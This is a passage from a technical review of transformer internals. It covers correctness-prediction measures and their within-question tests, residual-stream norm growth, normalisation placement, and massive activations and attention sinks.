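StALT predicted correctness much better on the reasoning models, but counting tokens worked about as well. Furuya and Tanimura then grouped Qwen3 4B's answers by length and found that StALT still predicted correctness within the groups, so it reflects more than length, at least in that model.

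They also varied how much work the model had to do. On maths problems with whole-number answers, StALT rose when they turned on Qwen3 4B's thinking mode. It fell for both right and wrong answers when they put worked solutions in the prompt. It also fell when they trained the model on solutions to the same problems, while accuracy rose slightly. These results suggest that StALT tracks the amount of work more than the chance of success, since a model that has learned the solutions needs to do less work and makes fewer mistakes.

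The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Thinking mode greatly improved accuracy, but StALT was highest with thinking switched off. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that the longer answers contain many tokens for which the model only recalls facts, which lowers the average. This is plausible, but the same explanation could account for almost any fall in an average over tokens.

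### Right answers and wrong answers to the same question

In each run used to test CoE and StALT, the model answered each question once. The AUROC therefore compared right answers to some questions with wrong answers to others, never a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A score can do well on this test by correlating with how hard the question is, or with how bad the model is at the topic, even if it doesn't reflect how the attempt is going.

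Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, sets out the arithmetic. If a model attempts each question several times, then

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions),

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. A score that depends only on the question gives both members of such a pair the same value, so its AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5. With one attempt per question, λ is zero and the overall figure contains no within-question comparisons at all.

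Knowing the question can be enough to predict well whether a model will answer it correctly. Bulut took 192,000 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and predicted whether each was correct using only how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This gave an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published method for predicting correctness from the start of an answer. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 overall but 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem.

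He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, found a similar fall with four open models. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to predict whether each answer would be right. The probe read the last layer's output about 15% of the way through each answer.

| Dataset | AUROC across questions | AUROC within questions |
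|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

These are averages over the four models, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hardly changed on GSM8K, going from 0.63 to 0.62. He and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, matched by the stage each answer had reached. Using the final stage, these probes scored between 0.61 and 0.94 within questions. Hidden states evidently contain information about the quality of an attempt, though by the final stage the model has completed most of its work and may already have the answer.

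Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, looked for such information before the model states an answer. Kirin tested Ouro-RLTT, which runs the same 48 layers four times for each token, on synthetic logic questions. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of those tokens.

Much of this advantage disappeared once the comparison accounted for simple facts about the question, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps. On a second set of 1,164 questions, token probabilities combined with these facts scored 0.681, about the same as the hidden states at 0.683. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

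When right and wrong answers to the same question were paired, the probe still scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A classifier that used only the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the information was also in the text. In most pairs, the wrong answer reached a conclusion sooner, and the probe did well only in those pairs. Kirin's result on GSM8K was 53%, which is consistent with chance.

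These studies test hidden states in general, not update size alone, so they do not directly measure how CoE or StALT would perform within questions. Update size could in principle contain information that the probes missed, because a linear probe cannot calculate the length of an update and He and colleagues' probe used only one layer. The usual reason to think it does is the high AUROC of CoE and StALT, but both have been measured only across questions, where these results show that a high AUROC is possible without any information about the attempt.

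This matters less for the claim about difficulty. If update size predicted correctness because hard questions changed it, that would support the claim, but update size would also have to predict correctness better than other properties of the question do. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes training a classifier on the year, topic, length and keywords of the prompt, and crediting a hidden-state probe only with its improvement over that classifier. Answer length needs a similar check. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a simple length rule beat the probes in all 20 runs of one pooled test.

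### A measure that cannot vary

By definition, some measures of depth give nearly the same result for every input. In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 GSM8K problems. They computed the average length of the stream at each layer and called a layer active if its value was above the median across layers for that input. About half the layers are therefore active however easy or hard the problem is.

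They also counted "reasoning hops", layers where the length of the stream changes sharply. The threshold was the 75th percentile of the changes for the same input, so about a quarter of the layers always qualify, or seven in a model with 28 layers. The reported average was 7.00 both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and also in a smaller model with the same number of layers.

Their overall depth score is

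0.4 × (share of active layers) + 0.3 × (share of hop layers) + 0.3 × (spread of stream lengths across layers).

With the shares fixed at about 0.5 and 0.25, the first two terms always add up to about 0.275. Only the spread can vary, and it mostly reflects how much the stream lengthens with depth. More than 90% of the scores fell within a window of 0.01, and they had no significant correlation with correctness (r = 0.03, p = 0.48). The formula would have given a narrow range in almost any case, but Sahoo and colleagues took the narrow range as a sign that the model uses the same depth however complex the problem is.

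The fixed count also affects the measure of whether the model's hops match the problem. This measure compares the share of hop layers with the expected number of reasoning steps divided by the number of layers. Since the share of hop layers is constant, the result depends only on the expected number of steps. It is about 0.46 for a two-step problem, 0.65 for a four-step problem and 1 for a seven-step problem, whatever the model does.

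A threshold set once from a separate group of inputs would avoid this flaw, because the number of layers that exceed it could then differ between problems. Both Furuya and Tanimura's averages and the number of deep-thinking tokens, which are tokens whose predictions change substantially in late layers, can also differ between answers.

### Measuring unpredictability instead of distance

A residual stream can change a lot in a completely routine way. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, therefore measured how hard a hidden state is to predict from earlier ones. They added a component called the PHi layer (for "prediction of hidden states") to the middle of a network.

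The PHi layer compresses each token's stream into a shorter description, called a latent code, and rebuilds the stream from it for the layers above. Its encoder produces a probability distribution q over possible codes. A separate predictor computes a second distribution, p, from the codes of earlier tokens alone. The PHi loss is the KL divergence of q from p, which measures how much information the current token's code adds beyond what the earlier codes predict.

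In the simplest case, the code is one number and both distributions are bell curves with a variance of 1. The PHi loss is then half the squared difference between their means. If the encoder's and predictor's means are both 100, the loss is zero, however far the stream moved. If the predictor's mean is 98 instead, the loss is 2 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm).

Training minimises the PHi loss together with the next-token prediction error. Keeping unpredictable information in the code raises the PHi loss, so it is worthwhile only if it helps with later predictions. This is meant to stop noise from counting as computation.

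Herrmann and colleagues tested the idea on a 12-layer transformer and on an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes tokens one after another. They trained each on four kinds of sequence:

- fixed sequences that the network could memorise
- sequences from a small set of rule systems that it could memorise
- sequences from a new rule system each time, which it had to work out from examples in the input
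- random tokens

Next-token error was highest for the random tokens, where there is nothing to work out. PHi loss was high only for the new rule systems. Among these, it increased with complexity, measured by the number of bits needed to write down the rules. The correlation between PHi loss and complexity was 0.37 after accounting for next-token error, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.43.

They then added a PHi layer to Llama 3.2 3B without changing the model's own weights. Step-by-step solutions to harder maths problems had a higher PHi loss, again after accounting for next-token error. When the model wrote its own solutions, those with a high PHi loss were more likely to be correct. Difficulty alone would probably have produced the opposite result, because harder problems raise the loss and the model should fail on them more often. But length or topic could still contribute, so this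 result needs the same within-question test as the others.

The PHi loss also has limits as a measure of how much a transformer computes. It compares tokens at a single depth, so it cannot show which layer did the computation or how many serial steps were needed. It depends on the quality of the predictor, since a weak predictor would give routine states a high loss. It also measures information rather than the computation needed to produce it, so an unusual name that the model must use later would raise the loss even if the model only had to copy it.

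## The view that update size mostly reflects growth of the residual stream

The residual stream tends to grow with depth, so updates can shrink relative to it even when each layer adds as much as the one before. Some of the decline that researchers have read as a sign of idle late layers could therefore come from the growth of the stream.

### Equal writes in a lengthening stream

In a pre-norm transformer, the stream's length doesn't affect what a sublayer writes. Suppose every sublayer writes a vector of length 1 in a direction unrelated to the others. Such vectors are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up. Ignoring the embedding, the stream has length of about √n after n writes, and the next update is about 1/√n times as long as the stream.

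| Writes so far | Length of the stream | Relative size of the next update | Angle by which it turns the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 27° |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 14° |
| 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 7° |

The 65th write is as long as the fifth but turns the stream only about a quarter as far. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation for independent random vectors. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) starts from an embedding of length 1 and gets a stream length of √(1 + n) after n writes, which is almost the same as √n in a deep model.

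Relative update size declines faster if the writes all point the same way, because the stream then has length n after n writes. The next relative update is 1/n, or about 0.016 after 64 writes. Figliolia and Millidge note that the stream can grow in nearly this way early in training, when layer outputs point roughly along the original embedding.

Equal writes are a good description of an untrained network. As Csordás and colleagues point out, normalisation gives every sublayer's output the same expected length at the start of training. *Transformers Get Stable*, a theoretical study of how signals pass through these networks, derives the matching result that the variance of the stream's coordinates grows linearly with depth. (Variance is proportional to squared length if the coordinates average zero, so linear growth in variance means that length grows as √n.)

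Trained models depart from this description in at least two ways. The formula predicts a smooth decline that is steepest in the first layers and is about 1% between layers 40 and 41 of an 80-layer model, so it can't explain the sharp mid-network drop in Llama 3.1 70B. It also predicts that doubling the number of layers would reduce the average angle by about 30%, but Liu and colleagues found a reduction of roughly half in the middle layers of the Pythia models.

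### Exponential growth in trained models

In 2023, two interpretability researchers found that the residual stream's length grows exponentially across layers in many trained models. They ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and measured the stream's length at every token except the first. From layer 5 to layer 41, it grew by about 4.5% per layer, almost fivefold in total. Perpendicular updates of equal size would have lengthened it less than threefold. Most of the other models they examined also showed long stretches of exponential growth, but in some models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, the stream became shorter in the later layers.

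*Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked the variance of the residual stream during training in a pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters. The variance grew linearly with depth at the start of training and exponentially with depth after several billion tokens, so the network learns the exponential pattern.

In GPT-2 XL, much of the growth comes from the weights. The MLP outputs lengthen at about the same rate as the stream, 4.5% per layer. When the MLPs received random inputs, all normalised in the same way, their outputs still grew at that rate between layers 30 and 43. The random inputs produced much longer outputs than real streams did, so this test reproduces the trend but not the actual lengths.

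The researchers favour the explanation that overshadowing old information is easier than cancelling it. To erase a vector v from the stream, a layer must write −v at the right length, but normalisation has removed the stream's length from the layer's input. If later layers write longer vectors instead, v becomes less important relative to the rest of the stream. At 4.5% growth per layer, the length of v relative to the stream halves in about 16 layers.

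The first token partly supports this explanation. It can't attend to any other token, so its stream is the same in every text and a layer could learn exactly what to subtract. In GPT-2 XL, the first token's stream grows very long and then shortens towards the end. The researchers still regarded their explanation as a guess. The streams that shorten in the EleutherAI models show that some networks also cancel old content at ordinary tokens.

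Exponential growth also changes what the simple derivation implies, because relative update size stays constant if updates lengthen as fast as the stream. It falls only where updates lengthen more slowly, as Csordás and colleagues saw in the models they measured. To explain this, they point to weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks the weights a little at each step and so discourages the large weights that longer outputs require. But many training set-ups exempt the gains in the normalisation layers from weight decay, and these gains can lengthen the outputs instead. Franke and colleagues think the gains are the likely source of the large outputs in their GPT-style model.

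Tokens at the same layer also have streams of different lengths. Figliolia and Millidge grouped streams by direction and compared the lengths within each group. In their 18-layer model, the 10th percentile was 0.72 times the group's average length and the 90th percentile was 1.30 times. The same update would be 1.8 times as large relative to the shorter stream as to the longer one. Relative update size can therefore differ between easy and hard inputs because their streams differ in length, even when the layer writes the same vector.

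### What 4.5% growth implies about the update

A growth rate alone doesn't determine the size of the updates that produced it. If r is the relative update size, c the cosine between update and stream, and g the factor by which the stream lengthens, then

g² = 1 + 2rc + r².

Setting g to 1.045 gives very different updates depending on their direction:

| Cosine of update with stream | Relative update size | Angle by which the stream turns | Cosine score |
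|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (aligned) | 0.045 | 0° | 0 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 0.30 | 17° | 0.04 |
| −0.5 (partly opposed) | 1.08 | 64° | 0.56 |

In the first case, the layer only lengthens the stream. In the last, it writes a vector longer than the stream, and most of the stream's new direction comes from the update. A graph of stream length would look the same in all three cases. The growth rate gives only a lower limit on the update's length, since an update can't be shorter than the amount by which it lengthens the stream.

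Lombardo and colleagues found that updates are roughly perpendicular to the stream in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, so the middle case is the most realistic for models like those. In that case, it is easy to underestimate how much a layer changes the stream if one looks only at norm growth. A relative update of 0.30 lengthens the stream by only about 4.5% because nearly all of the update changes the stream's direction.

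### The curse of depth

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness of late layers to the growth of the stream. The argument is based on a layer's derivative, which describes how its output responds to a small change in its input. In a pre-norm layer, the derivative consists of the identity, which passes the change on as it is, and the response of the sublayers. Normalisation divides the change by the stream's length before it reaches a sublayer, so if the stream is ten times as long, the sublayer's response is a tenth as large. If the stream is long enough, the layer does little more than copy its input to its output.

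Sun and colleagues then prove that the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth, assuming that the stream's coordinates and the weights are independent and normally distributed. In the exponential case, their upper bound on the derivative of the whole network approaches a constant as layers are added, which they take to mean that very deep layers are close to identity maps. In the linear case, the bound keeps rising.

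The proof doesn't establish that the variance grows exponentially. In the proof's formula, each layer multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/σ, where σ is the square root of the variance. Taken literally, this adds about a half to σ at every layer, so the variance grows quadratically. Measurements of trained models, such as those by Kim and colleagues, are better evidence for exponential growth.

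Sun and colleagues' experiments are more convincing about the role of normalisation. They trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalised the stream. Late layers barely changed the stream's direction in the pre-norm model, while early layers barely changed it in the post-norm model, which normalised the stream after each addition. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied the depth of pre-norm models while keeping their width fixed, and reports that deeper models had a higher variance at the last layer and made poorer use of their layers. This fits the theory, but many other things change with depth too.

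Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling as a remedy, which multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. The input is half as large in layer 4 and an eighth as large in layer 64. In a 130-million-parameter model, this kept the last layer's variance at about 25, compared with up to 175 without the scaling. That difference corresponds to a stream about 2.6 times shorter.

LayerNorm Scaling also reduces what late layers write, so it is less obvious why it should help them. Suppose each layer's output is proportional to its input and the stream starts at length 1. After 64 layers, the scaled stream has length 2.4 instead of 8.1, but the next write has length 0.12 instead of 1. The relative update is 0.05, compared with 0.12 without scaling. In an untrained network, LayerNorm Scaling therefore makes late relative updates smaller. Any larger role for late layers has to come from training,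 which could, for example, increase their weights or gains.

Sun and colleagues found larger turns, more important late layers and better predictions after training. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) fell from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-parameter model. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

Kapl and colleagues found no such advantage in prediction, though their scaled model did rely less on its late layers. The model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens. Its loss was 1.97, compared with 1.96 without LayerNorm Scaling. The benefit may fade with longer training, since they used 20 times as many tokens as the other group on a model a quarter of the size. This is only one possible reason, because the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

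### Why the length of the stream matters

Even if norm growth explains small relative updates, they reflect a real decline in the influence of late layers, because a layer must write a longer vector to turn a longer stream by the same angle. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), which proposes another way of combining layers, describes deep layers as having to produce disproportionately large outputs just to preserve their influence.

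Because the residual stream's norm grows across layers, a small relative update doesn't show that the computation inside a layer was simple. A late MLP can compute something complicated and add the result to a stream whose norm is so large that its direction barely changes. The result then has little effect on later computation unless a later layer amplifies it.

The length of the stream also affects learning. During training, the backward pass sends gradients from the output towards the input to compute how each weight should change. A gradient passing through a normalisation layer shrinks in proportion to the length of the stream at that point. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a study of how extremely large coordinates form during training, reports that the stream's magnitude has almost no effect in the forward pass but matters in the backward pass. Two models could therefore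 compute the same outputs from streams of different lengths and still learn differently from the next batch of text.

*The residual growth landscape*, a 2026 preprint, tests whether the uneven growth of the stream serves a purpose. It covers 43 open models from 15 families, with 70 million to 4 billion parameters. The stream's length at the last layer ranged from 5 times its length at the first layer in OLMo-2 to 2,747 times in Qwen3-1.7B. This ratio did not correlate with the number of parameters (r = 0.04, p = 0.78).

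In nine of the models, the study rescaled the layers so that the stream grew at a uniform rate. Perplexity worsened in eight of them, rising by 2,073% in Qwen3-0.6B. The preprint concludes that uneven growth is a learned feature of these models rather than a defect of the architecture.

This is good evidence that trained models depend on their particular pattern of growth, but it doesn't show that the pattern is the best one. The rescaling was done after training, when every layer's weights had adapted to the old lengths, so almost any large change would have done damage. Testing the architecture fairly would require training models with controlled growth from the beginning.

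The study also deleted layers progressively and found no correlation between growth and resilience (r = −0.09, p = 0.80). Falcon-H1, with a growth factor of 9, was the most fragile, while GPT-2 XL, with a factor of 510, got worse gradually. This counts against a simple rule that faster growth makes layers more dispensable. But with about ten models, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly −0.7 to 0.6, so a substantial relationship in either direction remains possible.

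The figure for GPT-2 XL also shows how much measured growth depends on the method. Growth of 4.5% per layer through the whole model would lengthen the stream only about eightfold. A factor of 510 requires much faster growth somewhere, perhaps in the first few layers or at a few unusual tokens. According to the preprint, growth factors from its different experiments aren't directly comparable because the measurement set-ups differed.

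### How far back a layer can read

One of the researchers who made the GPT-2 XL measurements suggested that norm growth limits how many layers a circuit can span. (A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a computation.) Suppose the first layer writes a vector of length 5 into a stream of length 100, and the stream then grows by 5% per layer. After 30 more layers, the stream has length 432, and the vector's relative size has fallen from 5% to about 1.2%. Later layers might make little use of it.

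The proposal defines a model's effective layer horizon as the smallest number k for which every layer could read only the outputs of the previous k layers without noticeably changing the model's behaviour. With a horizon of 1, information would survive only if each layer passed it to the next, so every circuit would run through every layer. If a late layer reads something directly from the embedding, the horizon must cover almost the whole network.

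The length of the horizon bears on the number of serial steps. A short horizon would be evidence that late layers build on intermediate results rather than make independent adjustments. But late layers could also make independent adjustments with a short horizon, if several of them read the same result from a layer shortly before them.

Another researcher tested the idea by limiting how far back each sublayer of GPT-2 XL could read earlier outputs. With a very short horizon, the loss was nearly 9. As the horizon increased, the loss fell smoothly towards the model's normal 3.14, fastest between horizons of 10 and 25. The importance of earlier outputs therefore seems to fade gradually.

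The experiment makes the fading look stronger than it is. A horizon of 25 doesn't restrict the first 25 layers, because there are no outputs from further back to remove. As the horizon increases, fewer layers are affected, so the loss would improve even if old and new outputs were equally useful. Restricting only the layers after 25 and comparing horizons up to 25 would avoid this problem. Removing old outputs also shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation gives the remaining outputs more weight than they had in training.

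Norm growth makes old information harder to read, especially with weight decay, but later layers can still use it. If the norm grows 4.5% per layer, a vector still has a fifth of its original relative size after 36 layers, and a later sublayer can compensate with weights five times as large in that direction.

### Other placements of normalisation

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm. Some recent models normalise both the input and the output of each sublayer, a third arrangement that Kim and colleagues call Peri-LN. In the table, h is the stream and f is a sublayer.

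| | Stream after the sublayer | Growth of the stream | Relative update size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | Norm(h + f(h)) | Almost none | Can stay constant with depth |
| Pre-norm | h + f(Norm(h)) | Often exponential after training | Depends on how fast outputs lengthen |
| Peri-LN | h + Norm(f(Norm(h))) | Variance roughly linear | Falls roughly as 1/√n if the gains are equal |

Post-norm prevents growth by shrinking the old content. If the stream and a perpendicular update both have length 1, their sum has length √2, and normalising it back to 1 multiplies everything already in the stream by 0.71. After ten such updates, the original content has 1/32 of its former length. In the pre-norm example, after 64 writes, a vector of length 1 is still an eighth as long as the stream.

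*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) describes this as a trade-off. For each layer, one can divide the sublayer's response to a small change by the part of the change that simply passes through. Post-norm keeps this ratio constant with depth. Gradients then travel through many layers in succession and lose rank, ending up confined to a few directions, which makes deep networks hard to train. Under pre-norm, the ratio falls with depth, which preserves rank but makes the deep layers behave more like a collection of shallow networks whose outputs are added together.

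This links norm growth to the finding that late layers rarely use one another's results. If three layers each have a ratio of 0.5, the path through all three has a weight of 0.125. If each has a ratio of 0.125, the weight is only 0.002. Growth in the stream's norm therefore weakens chains of layers much more than single layers. Everett's analysis covers mainly networks without attention at the start of training, so it shows a tendency of the architecture that training could strengthen or overcome.

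Peri-LN changes the meaning of update size more directly, because its second normalisation sets the length of each sublayer's output, apart from a learned gain. Whether a sublayer produces a vector of length 0.1 or 100, the update has about the same length, so its absolute size carries little information about what the sublayer computed. Kim and colleagues identify Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as models of this kind, which fits the survey of 43 models, where OLMo 2's residual stream grew most slowly. In Kim and colleagues' comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, Peri-LN had a lower loss than pre-norm (3.18 against 3.29).

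Figliolia and Millidge went further and built control of the updates' relative size into the network. Their design removes the part of each update that lies along the stream, so the update can only turn the stream, and scales the rest to the stream's current length. They trained models with 18 to 40 layers and the same total number of parameters. The new design had a lower loss than the ordinary one at every depth, and its advantage was largest in the deepest model. The total angle the stream turned rose roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the new design, but more slowly in the ordinary models.

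Rescaling a finished model can't provide this kind of test, and the result suggests that norm growth does limit deep layers. But the design also adds a learned control on how much each layer writes for each token, so the improvement may not come from the stream's norm alone.

Slower growth doesn't always lead to better deep models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several designs in networks with up to 512 layers. Pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling, which both restrain growth, got worse beyond 96 layers, and post-norm failed to train at 192 layers or more. If norm growth were the main obstacle to using depth, the two designs that restrain it should keep improving to greater depths than pre-norm. The training procedure also matters. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) found that pre-norm and post-norm were almost tied when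 all layers trained together, but post-norm did better when layers were added during training.

Some of the largest open-weight models no longer use a plain sum of layer outputs. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the sum with attention residuals, which let a later layer give an early output more weight than a recent one. This made the size of the outputs more even across depth in a model with 48 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses the same method, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In such models, the length of an output relative to a running total doesn't indicate how much of it the next layer receives.

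## How outlier coordinates and routine content dominate an update's length

The residual stream lengthens gradually at most tokens, but at a few tokens one or two coordinates account for almost all of its length. While those coordinates stay constant, a layer can rewrite all the others and its update will still look tiny relative to the stream's length.

### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found these outliers in many models and named them massive activations. A value counts as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2.

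The outliers occupy the same few coordinates for every input, and only certain tokens have them. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, only the first token has them. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or line break has them too. In Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, they also appear at other delimiters and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "of".

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced which sublayers write the outliers and which remove them in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 writes them and the MLP in layer 31 removes them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In the 36-layer Qwen3 8B, layer 7 writes them and layers 35 and 36 remove them. The layers in between typically change these coordinates by only a hundredth to a thousandth of their value.

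The MLPs in these models can produce such large values because they multiply two linear functions of their input together. One of the two first passes through a nonlinear function, but this has almost no effect at the tokens in question. For an outlier coordinate, the MLP's output is approximately

λ(s · x)²,

where x is the normalised stream, s is a direction of length 1, and λ is a large number that depends on the weights. If the part of x along s grows from 1 to 10, the output grows a hundredfold. All the outlier coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become large together and keep almost fixed ratios to one another.

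The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention sublayer applies the same linear function to it in every text. In the early layers, this moves almost any vector towards s. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. Delimiters behave similarly because many early attention heads at a delimiter put most of their weight on the delimiter itself.

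### From outliers to attention sinks

Normalisation makes the other coordinates of such a stream tiny. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest of the stream's 4,096 coordinates average about 2,557 and −1,507. Without the gains, normalisation turns these two values into about 55 and −33, and a typical value of 0.2 into 0.004. Later sublayers therefore receive almost the same input from every token with massive activations. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the first token's stream in Qwen3 4B kept nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the text.

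This near-constant input helps create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content. An attention head sets its weights by comparing the current token's query vector with each available token's key vector, and the weights must add up to one. A constant input gives a constant key. In many heads, the queries match this key better than the others, so most of the weight goes to the first token. The vector a head copies from a sink is usually short, so the head adds little to the stream when it has nothing relevant to copy.

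The model depends on the outliers, but their exact values contain almost no information about the text. In the 2024 study, setting the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity. Replacing them with their averages over 100 texts left it at 5.47.

Models can also do well when trained from the start with much smaller outliers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. In the table, the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

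| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Pre-norm without weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Normalisation before and after each sublayer | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Each coordinate squashed separately instead of normalised | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Pre-norm with an input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |

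The largest activation varies eightyfold across the designs, but perplexity hardly changes. Sinks remain common in two of the designs with small outliers, so massive activations are not the only way to produce a sink.

### How they arise in training

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, suggest why ordinary pre-norm models develop these large values. Gradients travel back through an attention head along the same weights that carried information forward, so if a thousand later tokens attend to the first one, it receives gradients from all of them. At the input to attention, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Normalisation divides gradients by the length of the residual stream vector, so a very long vector at the first token shrinks its gradients before they reach earlier layers.

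To test this, they changed only the backward pass of a 0.3-billion-parameter model so that less gradient reached tokens with short value vectors (the vectors that attention copies). Massive activations became much smaller, but attention sinks largely remained. This is good evidence that the outliers' size helps regulate training, at least in the Llama-like models they studied.

Other parts of the training process determine which coordinates become outliers and how large they get. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compares three training runs of Pythia 410M with different random seeds. The three largest coordinates at the sink were completely different in each run. In one run, the same three remained the largest from about step 4,000 until training ended at step 143,000. In a smaller model, the peak size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling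 the weight decay would roughly halve the peak.

It's less clear whether a model needs an outlier at all. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, gave small models a separate stream for the final prediction, so that intermediate work wouldn't share it. The models developed an outlier there too, concentrated on the first token. In the 290-million-parameter model, the outlier was about 7 times as large as the median coordinate, compared with 28 times in the ordinary model. Vemula concludes that the outliers serve a function. Together with the training comparison above, this suggests that models benefit from some constant reference, but that it doesn't have to be enormous.

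### Clamping the outliers

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, fixed the three largest outlier coordinates after every layer, either at zero or at their median for that layer. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 67.5% to 4.9% in Llama 3 8B but didn't fall in GPT-2 or Pythia 410M. The loss rose in all three models, from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1. Fixing random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18.

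The Llama results show that these coordinates can cause attention sinks. Losing the sinks may not account for all the damage, because GPT-2 and Pythia also got much worse while keeping theirs. The experiment used only eight texts and clamped the coordinates at every token, including tokens where they had ordinary values.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that the sink did shrink when the weights that read the outlier coordinates into the keys were set to zero instead. Doing the same for three random coordinates had almost no effect. Normalisation may explain why the two interventions had different results. Removing an outlier from the stream shortens the stream vector, so normalisation enlarges the other coordinates at that token, and these could then sustain the sink. Zeroing only the key weights leaves the other coordinates as small as before.

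Stopping the outliers from forming has a smaller effect than Li's clamping. In Llama 3.2 1B, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) prevented the massive activations by lowering a single coordinate of the first token from 8.81 to −7.5 or below at the input to the MLP that writes them. The first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to about 46%, so it was still a strong attention sink.

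### What one outlier does to the measures

Suppose one coordinate of a stream is 1,000 and the other coordinates together have length 30. A layer leaves the 1,000 unchanged and replaces the rest with a perpendicular vector of length 30. The update has length 30√2, or about 42, and the stream has length 1,000.45, so the relative update size is 0.04. The cosine between input and output is 1,000² / (1,000² + 30²), so the cosine score, which is one minus the cosine, is 0.0009. Without the outlier coordinate, the relative update size would be 1.41 and the cosine score would be 1.

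The table also includes the layer that writes the 1,000 and the layer that removes it, assuming that they change nothing else.

| What the layer does | Relative size | Cosine score | Relative size without the outlier | Cosine score without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the 1,000 | 33 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces everything else | 0.04 | 0.0009 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Removes the 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |

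Leaving out one coordinate reverses the ranking of layers by update length. The layers that write and remove a constant in that coordinate look the most active when it is included, but completely inactive when it is left out.

*OrthoRank* (2025) shows this pattern in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. After the outliers appear, the sink token's stream hardly changes direction from layer to layer, while the streams of other tokens become less and less like their earlier versions.

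The small values in the middle row correctly show that the next sublayer's input barely changes. If the stream has 4,096 coordinates, normalisation gives it a length of 64. The outlier contributes almost all of this, and the other coordinates together have a length of only 1.9. The next sublayer will therefore respond much as before unless its weights greatly amplify the small coordinates. But once a late layer removes the outlier, normalisation enlarges the rest to length 64, and a change that barely affected the middle layers can then determine the prediction at that token.

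This matters little in practice at a start-of-text marker, whose stream is the same in every text. It could matter more at delimiters, where the model has to predict how the text continues.

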